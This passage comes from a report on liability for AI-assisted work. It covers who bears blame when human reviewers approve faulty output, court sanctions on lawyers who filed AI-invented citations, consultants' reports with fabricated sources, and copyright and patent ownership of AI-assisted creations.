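A provider can argue in its defence that the reviewer who signed off on an output caused the harm by releasing it. Providers already make a related argument against consumers. OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over medical advice by pointing to terms of service that warn users not to rely solely on ChatGPT, according to scenarica's newsletter article *the warning label*. Under the new EU directive, however, a reviewer's mistake does not reduce the provider's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. The provider may also share the blame for the reviewer's mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) attributes automation bias partly to the system's design, which the provider controls,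 and partly to working conditions, which the deployer controls.

### A reviewer without a stated purpose

Courts can judge a reviewer fairly only if they know what the reviewer was supposed to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that laws often add a person to an automated decision without saying what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that people are good at something the software does badly, and assume that a combination will have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, for example when a slow person defers to a faulty machine.

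Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for the person in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the system down and taking responsibility. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, but someone who explains it only needs to understand it, and someone who is there to absorb blame needs no power.

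Liability rules can reward firms for giving a person nominal control of a system, because that person may shield the system's designer from liability. Regulation can have a similar effect. In the United States, software that supports a doctor who can independently review its advice generally doesn't need approval as a medical device. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure its sepsis warning system qualified for this exemption. By contrast, the maker of IDx-DR, a system that makes diagnoses without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance for it.

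In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Green also argues that requiring it makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about flawed systems and shifts blame from the people who chose them to those who operate them. An experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), supports the claim that people mostly can't provide this oversight. Participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

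Green illustrates shifting blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require a public agency to justify such a system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

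Even poor review may prevent a lot of harm. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when it acted alone, compared with 44 per cent when a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Still, a system that gets 44 per cent of its accusations wrong should not be in use, and having reviewers could make it easier to defend.

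Another reply to Green is that review can improve. Green accepts that it's an open question how much, and later trials, such as one where accuracy cues improved doctors' reasoning, give some grounds for hope. Green also complained that no policy defined "meaningful" oversight, but California's rules and the ICO's draft guidance now define it. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because it can't address every risk. This answers Green's criticism only if the other layers exist. The presence of a reviewer should never count as evidence that the AI system is good enough.

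### What reasonable care would require

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes changing what courts expect of reviewers and their employers. The proposal starts from the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). If a precaution prevents only some of the harm, P should be the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm.

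At the invented insurer, lengthening a check from 3.6 to ten minutes costs 5.12 euros and raises the detection rate from 35 to 70 per cent. Since 4 per cent of drafts are wrong, the longer check prevents an error in 0.04 × 0.35 = 1.4 per cent of drafts. If an error costs 300 euros, the longer check saves 4.20 euros per draft, less than it costs, so skipping it isn't negligent. If an error costs 2,400 euros, the check saves 33.60 euros per draft, so skipping it is negligent. The 300 euros included only the insurer's own loss, but the victim's loss counts in negligence law. The burden also falls on the employer, because Keller doesn't decide how long a check may take.

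Htin argues that the formula stops working when an AI system detects patterns that people can't see. A doctor can't verify such a pattern at any cost, so B is effectively infinite and nobody is negligent. Htin would therefore impose three more specific duties:

- **Deployers** must design the work around human abilities. They should slow reviewers down where necessary, show them how uncertain the system is, and train them on its failures.
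- **Developers** must show that the system is robust. If it does harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
- **Both** must monitor the system in use and report serious failures to a central database, which would give courts better estimates of P.

The duty on deployers would protect reviewers like Keller, because a court would have to examine the insurer's schedule as well as the reviewer's attention. But evidence for some of the measures is mixed. For example, Htin suggests that judges should record their reasoning before seeing a risk score, but forming a judgement first did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds. The duty on developers could turn into paperwork, since a company might follow every step of a general standard and still sell a system that nobody can check.

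### When heavier penalties stop helping

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) offers the closest formal result on whether heavier penalties would make reviewers more careful, although it deals with pay. It generalises Bastani and Cachon's finding that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI improves. The paper assumes that more effort always raises the detection rate, but with diminishing returns. Effort makes a difference only when the AI system is wrong, so if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping the reviewer working rises without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero.

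Penalties also give handlers less reason to read carefully as the AI improves. Suppose an insurer fines handlers 100 euros for each error they miss, and careful reading raises their detection rate from 35 to 70 per cent. When 4 per cent of drafts are wrong, careful reading saves a handler 0.04 × 0.35 × 100 = 1.40 euros per draft in expected fines. When 1 per cent are wrong, it saves 0.35 euros, so the fine would have to rise to 400 euros to have the same effect. Once the fine exceeds what a handler can pay, raising it further changes nothing. Rewarding handlers for catching deliberately planted errors avoids this problem, because the insurer can keep the number of planted errors constant as the AI improves.

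Liability can also make people avoid an AI system instead of checking it better. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor who is liable for following wrong advice from a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. As liability rises, the doctor at first uses the tool less for those patients. When liability rises further, use recovers because the developer responds by making the tool more accurate for them. The model assumes that the doctor knows the tool's accuracy for each group, and it leaves out malpractice.

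Bauer's model concerns penalties that firms promise to pay their clients if the work fails. A client can't see whether a firm has reviewers who can actually correct the AI system, but a firm that has them can show it by promising a large penalty. If the client can prove only half of all failures, the penalty must be twice the loss to compensate the client on average. Once the penalty exceeds either what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce, raising it further no longer helps distinguish good firms from bad ones.

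The limit courts set may depend on the market. English courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they would recognise an interest in real human backup only if such promises could already distinguish good firms from bad. Courts could therefore settle on enforcing large sums or only the actual loss. A long withdrawal of insurance could lead them to enforce only the actual loss, and they might continue to do so after cover returned.

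The model also assumes that firms always promise the largest sum the law might allow, and that courts enforce either the full sum or only compensation. A computer has checked the central part of the proof, but Bauer based the model's values on legal sources and earlier work, not on estimates from court data. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised this interest.

### How mock jurors move the blame

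Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once.

The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. One participant had put 15 per cent on the AI system, 40 on the deployer, 35 on the user and 10 on the victim. The second time, the deployer's share fell to 30 per cent, while the user's rose to 45 and the victim's to 25.

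In 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, at least part of the system's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Many participants may have just scaled up the other parties' shares to reach 100 per cent. After allowing for that, blame still moved towards the user or the victim in 27 per cent of answers. Blame placed on victims can cost them compensation, because some US states deny it to anyone who was even partly at fault.

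None of the cases included a professional reviewer, so the experiment can't show how much of the blame would fall on someone like Keller. Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues review had mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, but in another, people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers.

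*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a formal rule. A reviewer is responsible if the AI system flagged the case and a person working alone would have made the same mistake. Otherwise, responsibility lies with the AI system and whoever designed the flagging. If Keller would have read "two days" correctly without the misleading draft, Keller would not be responsible. The rule accounts for anchoring, but it seems too lenient towards a reviewer who had the report and enough time to read it. A court would also struggle to establish what Keller would have done alone.

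### When the provider holds the evidence

To recover its loss from the provider, the insurer has to show how the AI system misread the report. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot warns that firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds applied. If the provider updated the model that week, the insurer may be unable to prove which version made the mistake.

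In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) points out that developers can design the records that their own liability will later depend on. For example, a log might record that a reviewer clicked past a warning but not that the same warning appeared on every case. In Chan's model, strong liability for AI errors works well only if the record distinguishes those errors from other causes of harm, such as a patient not following the treatment.

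The disclosure rules in the new EU directive are meant to help injured people, not firms trying to recover their own financial losses from a supplier. A deployer should therefore make sure its contract with the supplier gives it access to version histories and full logs.

### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover certain losses its customer suffers. It can move money between provider and deployer, but it doesn't limit what the injured person may claim. Suppose the insurer's contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If the insurer pays 0.50 euros a draft for 1,000 drafts on each of 250 working days, the cap is 125,000 euros. If a faulty update then causes 200 wrongful refusals, and each costs 3,000 euros in legal fees and compensation on top of the original claim, the loss is 600,000 euros, of which the insurer bears 475,000. It may have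 to bear the whole loss if the contract made careful human review a condition of the indemnity and Keller's colleagues released the letters unread.

The insurer's own liability policy may not cover the rest. In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI became available for general liability policies in the United States. In Bauer's model, these exclusions limit what a firm can credibly promise to what it can pay from its own capital. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a wrongful refusal would more likely fall under professional liability cover, which has its own exclusions. A reviewer's sign-off may not restore the cover, because an exclusion can apply to output that AI produced even if a person approved it.

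## Personal duties to verify: lawyers and consultants

Long before they used AI, American lawyers had to answer for every citation in the court filings they signed, so their work is a good test of whether a personal duty makes people check. Lawyers also meet most of the conditions for fair accountability. They can look up a cited case, have the training to understand it and are free to refuse to sign, though they sometimes lack time.

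### What a signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. Honest belief is not a complete defence. One federal appeals court has held that judges can punish lawyers for what they should have known as well as for what they knew. Many state courts have similar rules.

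The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, candour to the court and supervision, to generative AI. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion bases the level of verification on the tool and the task, and requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on which uses the firm permits. The association's model rules also oblige supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff comply. Supervisors are responsible for a junior's breach if they ordered or approved it, or knew of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

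Florida has adopted a more concrete duty. Since 28 May 2026, anyone who signs a court filing there must certify that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). The requirement replaced varying local orders on disclosing AI use. A signer can meet it by opening every cited case, whichever tool produced the draft.

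Other duties are harder to meet. According to *From Process to Evidence*, checking citations is a defined task with adequate tools, but lawyers have little evidence to draw on for their duty to understand what generative AI can and can't do. Needham (2025), in *Regulation of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, similarly objects to guidance that asks lawyers to confirm how a provider handles their prompts, because they would need proprietary information that the provider won't release. Needham wants regulators to investigate instead.

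### What the best-known count includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 by mid-November, with over 800 involving licensed lawyers. Britain has a smaller tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

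An entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally means that a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The list excludes mere allegations by an opponent, but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and not confirmed. Entries can record warnings as well as penalties.

Most entries in the database don't involve a professional reviewer. Of the American entries, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. A litigant who has never used a legal database may not know that an AI system can invent a case, but eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* treated all 1,812 entries as of late July as examples of automation bias.

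The database has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 entries in mid-2025. The database grew by about 360 entries between mid-May and late July 2026 and by about 370 in the next ten weeks, a fairly steady rate of about five a day. These figures are based on when entries were added, and a court may have ruled months earlier.

### Four ways to sign for an unchecked citation

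In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented and nobody had checked. When the other side couldn't find the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

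In a Delaware case, a senior lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and relied on other people to check it. The defendants found invented quotations in the brief five days after he filed it, and he attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. The judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), held that a lawyer can't delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

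His correction made things worse. He needed to reread the cases, but instead he removed the quotation marks from the invented passages and kept the claims. The brief still cited one decision for a principle about fiduciaries' financial interests, although that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes the outcome in November 2026. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He had to pay $2,500 himself. The court spared the firm because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. That seems fair to the firm, but it also means the policy protected the firm despite failing to stop the error. The lawyer who signed is not an obvious case of a moral crumple zone, since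 he had the seniority and the means to check.

Sharing the work among more lawyers doesn't necessarily prevent unverified citations. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026) concerns two filings in a patent case. One lawyer drafted most of the text with AI while two of his relatives were seriously ill, and didn't verify the citations. The lead lawyer never looked at the filings. The local lawyer received them on the day they were due and read them in full, but trusted the drafters' citations. The court found that all five lawyers who signed had broken Rule 11. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the other four in proportion to their roles.

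Courts differ on how much receiving a draft late excuses a lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware federal case found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The Kansas lawyer was in a similar position but was sanctioned. A firm that sends its local lawyer a filing on the final afternoon leaves no time to review it before signing.

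The fourth failure is filing the wrong draft. In the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer asked the court to review an order, citing a case that didn't exist and others that didn't support his argument. The court dismissed the petition on 30 June and asked him to explain. He replied that he usually had AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the draft. He said he had done so this time, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

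The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that a mix-up would not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and on 12 August it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

He had also sent the court the version he said he meant to file, without the fake citations. It still didn't mention that Florida courts have no jurisdiction to hear such a petition, a point settled since at least 1979. The judges listed seven decisions that say so. So even if his account is accurate, he checked only the text the AI had written and missed the omission. The doctors and lawyers discussed earlier also had difficulty noticing omissions.

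### Whether sanctions work

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a total that grew each year despite the penalties, and concluded that the problem is not correcting itself. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers also use AI more, so these figures don't show that sanctions fail. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. *From Process to Evidence* describes a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to about 18 per cent in 2026. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for fakes. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers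 checked properly, so the error rate could have fallen while the count rose.

Better models may not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the early models' citations were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and a 74 per cent chance at the higher rate. Newer models may do better, but lawyers can't tell from a model's release date how carefully they need to check its citations.

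Tools made for lawyers carry the risk too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Banning only ChatGPT would not protect a firm from these errors.

The fines are usually small. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour spends six minutes checking each of 20 citations, at a total cost of $600. If the lawyer cared only about a $3,000 fine, the check would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of being fined by more than 20 percentage points. But most lawyers also risk losing clients and their licence. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the entries, and the largest payment was about $110,000.

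Some lawyers break the rules repeatedly. A Florida appeal court sanctioned one for "rampant use of hallucinated citations" in an opening brief and then in the reply (Rothstein-Youakim, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc*, 2026). In Ohio, a federal judge held two lawyers in contempt for repeated violations, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen*, 2026). Cases like these are likely to make news, so they don't show how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend, and no published study appears to have measured it. A regulator could do so by checking sanctioned lawyers' later filings and comparing them with those of similar lawyers.

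Such a study would need a baseline, because people made mistakes before AI. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten citation errors by human authors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, though these were typing mistakes rather than invented cases.

Sanctions may change how lawyers respond to a discovered error more than how carefully they check beforehand. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Colorado, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Such rulings give lawyers a strong reason to confess quickly, but their effect on checking is harder to see. Accountability had similarly mixed effects in experiments, where it made students more careful but not airline pilots.

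### Consultants and their clients

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. If a report contains invented sources, the client has to rely mainly on the contract.

An Australian government department paid Deloitte's Australian firm about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The published report cited academic works that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment, and it disclosed in a corrected version that the team had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The following month, a Newfoundland news site, The Independent, reported false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province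 for almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations.

Outsiders could find the errors in both reports because the reports were public, but most consulting reports stay with the client. A court filing goes to an opponent who gains from finding a mistake, and in the Delaware case that took five days. A client who has paid for advice has less reason to look for faults in it and may lack the expertise to find them. Consultants' errors are therefore probably less visible than lawyers', and the small number of known cases does not show that consultants check their work better.

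A client can write the missing duty to verify into the contract. It could borrow Florida's wording, require the consultant to certify that every source exists and is accurately cited, and hold back part of the fee until someone has checked a sample of the references. If a tenth of a report's references are fake, checking 20 at random gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Checks that leave proof

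The statement "I reviewed the draft" is hard to confirm or refute, so an instruction to review a draft should specify steps that leave something a colleague can inspect. The first three rows of this table follow Hicks, and the last two address the JMOR case.

| Error | Check | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look it up in a court database | A link to the decision |
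| The case doesn't support the point | Read the relevant passage | The page number and a sentence copied from the decision |
| A later court overturned it | Use a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts treated a case | A dated result |
| The draft omits a case that decides the matter | Search for opposing authority without using the draft | The saved searches |
| Someone files the wrong version | Compare the approved file with the one uploaded | Two matching fingerprints |

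A file's hash is a short code that a program calculates from its contents. Changing one character almost certainly produces a different code, so a mismatch would have alerted the JMOR lawyer before he filed. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins likewise recommends tying each approval to a specific version. A log of approved versions would also help a court tell a real mix-up from an invented one. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention that AI had produced them. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had knowingly breached his duty of candour.

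Hopkins also gives an example of why a reviewer needs to look outside the document. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature, and rereading them would have revealed little. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the AI-generated transcripts.

Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 390 passages, many with planted citation errors. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84 per cent of the errors, but only 41 per cent of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, caught 63 per cent, and 76 per cent of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found 95 per cent of altered quotations but only 53 per cent of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.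 Some checkers flagged cases as fake just because they weren't in a free database. A lawyer can use such a tool to decide what to read first, but still needs to open the sources when it flags nothing.

As with the insurer's letters, a document that AI edits after it has been checked needs another check, because shortening an argument can alter a quotation or attach a case to a different claim. Hopkins points out that a tool that saves 10 minutes of drafting may require 15 minutes of checking. A firm that counts only the drafting time saved will give its lawyers too little time to verify what they sign.

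## Intellectual property: ownership of AI-assisted work and infringement

Even if a draft is accurate, the firm may have no copyright in it, or part of it may belong to someone else.

In the United States, a firm normally owns what its employees write at work, because the law treats the employer as the author of a "work made for hire". An AI system can't be an employee or sign a contract, so the firm owns only what its people contributed. Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid to Overturn Human-Only Creation* adds that no contract can turn a machine into an author. A provider whose terms assign the output to the customer can transfer only the rights that exist, and there may be none.

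A lack of copyright matters little for an insurer's letter refusing a claim, but it matters more for a company that sells software, manuals or market research. The company may be unable to stop competitors from copying its work, and it has less to license or to show a buyer of the business, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*.

### The human-authorship rule

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the author as the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, and claimed no creative part in the picture. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. That leaves the ruling in place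 without endorsing it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in another case.

Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the appeals court didn't have to decide how much human contribution copyright requires. Most commercial work depends on that question. The best official answer is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which concludes that using AI to assist a human author doesn't affect copyright, that purely AI-generated material can't be copyrighted, and that officials must judge everything in between case by case. It adds that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors.

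To show how much a prompt leaves to the system, the Copyright Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt also requested. The system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. The Copyright Office compares the user to a client who describes a sculpture to an artist. Under older case law, the artist is the author because the client has supplied only ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. A client can be the author only if the other party does little more than transcribe, as when a printer followed exact instructions for a set of maps.

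In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't strengthen a copyright claim, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and copyright doesn't reward effort. Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI tool Midjourney and then refined it in Photoshop, is challenging this view in a Colorado federal court. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), he argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture. In its report, the Copyright Office answers this kind of argument by saying that a photographer chooses the angle, location and exposure. That answer works well for a carefully planned wildlife photograph, but less well for a snapshot on a phone that sets its own focus and exposure.

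The government also says that Allen could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the AI-generated parts, which he declined to do. Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. American courts have therefore still not decided how much prompting and editing makes someone an author.

Ankit Sahni's case may be a tougher test of the rule than Allen's. Sahni took a photograph of a sunset and had an AI tool render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and he sued in May 2026. Because Sahni started from his own photograph, it is harder to say what he should disclaim than what Allen should. But both men argue that the Copyright Office acted arbitrarily, and IP & Media Law Updates points out that a win might only require the Office to look at the facts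 more closely.

### Checking is not writing

Most reviewers do much less than Allen. The table applies the Copyright Office's approach to what a reviewer might do.

| What the person does | Does it add authorship? |
|---|---|
| Checks the facts and approves the text | No |
| Picks the best of ten drafts | No, since choosing one output isn't a creative act in itself |
| Arranges many AI-made passages or images creatively | Possibly, in the arrangement |
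| Feeds in their own text or drawing, which remains recognisable in the output | Yes, in their own material |
| Rewrites passages | Possibly, in the new wording |

Sign-off records who is responsible for a text, not who wrote it. Keller reviewed the letter about the kitchen floor carefully but deleted only one sentence, so the review almost certainly gave the insurer no copyright in the letter.

Even heavy editing of AI output may give a firm less copyright protection than it expects. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* describes a book that Elisa Shupe made from ChatGPT's output. Her lawyers said she had adjusted almost every line. The Copyright Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text, but not the sentences. She can object if someone rearranges the book without permission, but has a much weaker case against someone who copies a paragraph.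 Similarly, the artist Kris Kashtanova has copyright in the words and layout of a comic book, but not in the images that Midjourney made for it.

As AI systems improve, reviewers will have fewer reasons to change a draft, so firms will own less of what they publish. Having people write the parts that competitors would most want to copy makes more sense than having them rewrite good drafts just to secure the copyright, because rewriting takes time and can introduce errors.

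### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case about a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The user had used over 150 prompts and adjusted the result. The court agreed that copyright needs a human author, but found that these choices reflected the user's "intellectual achievements" and personal expression, so it recognised the user as the author.

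Allen used about four times as many prompts as the Beijing user and was refused registration. The two authorities apply nearly the same principle but disagree about what counts as control. The Beijing court found the user's choices sufficient, while the US Copyright Office requires control over how the machine carries them out. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the Beijing decision, so a firm can't be certain of the same result in China. Still, a company that sells in both countries may be able to stop others from copying an image in one but not the other.

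### Who invented it

Patents depend on who thought of the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) states that only people can be inventors and that AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment. Under the guidance, examiners should reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. A person qualifies as an inventor through "conception", which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The inventor must have settled on a particular way to solve the problem, so a broad aim or a plan for research isn't enough.

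Two hypothetical chemists each want a coating that stops pipes from leaking. The first asks an AI system for suggestions, gets the name of a family of polymers, and works out the ingredients and proportions. That chemist conceived the coating. The second enters the goal and receives a complete formula that works on the first try.

It is unclear whether the second chemist counts as an inventor. Under the guidance, AI systems can "generate ideas" and still be tools, which supports the chemist's claim. But conception has to happen in the inventor's mind, and this chemist may only have read about a solution that already existed. The guidance also requires the inventor of a new plant to have contributed to creating it, so appreciating its uniqueness and reproducing it isn't enough. If courts took the same view of chemistry, nobody could patent the second coating.

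The previous guidance, from February 2024, applied the test for joint inventors to such cases, requiring each person to have made a significant contribution. USPTO withdrew it, reasoning that an AI system can't be a joint inventor, so a person working alone with AI has no co-inventor. That reasoning is coherent, but the withdrawal removes the test that most directly addressed the second chemist. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) finds no bright line for either copyright or patents.

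The problem may go unnoticed for years. The patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, but a competitor whom the firm later sues has a strong incentive to check whether they are. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore advises firms to document what people contributed. The most useful record would be a dated note of what the chemist had in mind before asking the AI, with the prompts, the answers and the chemist's changes.

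### How an output can infringe

A firm can infringe copyright without knowing that a passage is copied. A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, so if the same passage occurs many times in the training data, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. Protected material can also come from a user who pastes in a competitor's brochure and asks for something similar, or from a search tool that fetches a web page for the model to rewrite.

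AI-generated code may also carry false information about its origin. In 2021 a programmer showed that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, could reproduce a well-known routine from the video game *Quake III*, including the original comments, and then add the wrong licence.

Many of the large American lawsuits are against AI companies and concern training. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes their critical question as whether models promote new expression or substitute for the works they were trained on. Outputs are also in dispute. According to Sookman, a New York judge in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* ruled in December 2025 that claims of copyright infringement by OpenAI's outputs could proceed, as could claims over the deliberate removal of copyright notices.

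Users of AI can also be sued. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, alleges that Tesla used AI to imitate a scene from the film for a product launch after Alcon had refused permission. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court declined to decide at an early stage whether this was fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. In another case, a freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive book covers from his art. A judge dismissed his claims in July 2026, at least for now, because he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Copyright doesn't protect a style or an idea, so a vague resemblance is not enough. The number of cases is still growing. Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright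 lawsuits in one month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

A reviewer can rarely spot a copied passage unaided, because nothing in it looks wrong and it may well be better than the rest of the draft. To recognise it, the reviewer must have seen the original and remember it. A developer who has read a million lines of other people's code has seen well under 0.1 per cent of public code, which runs to far more than a billion lines.

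### Similarity search and licence scanning

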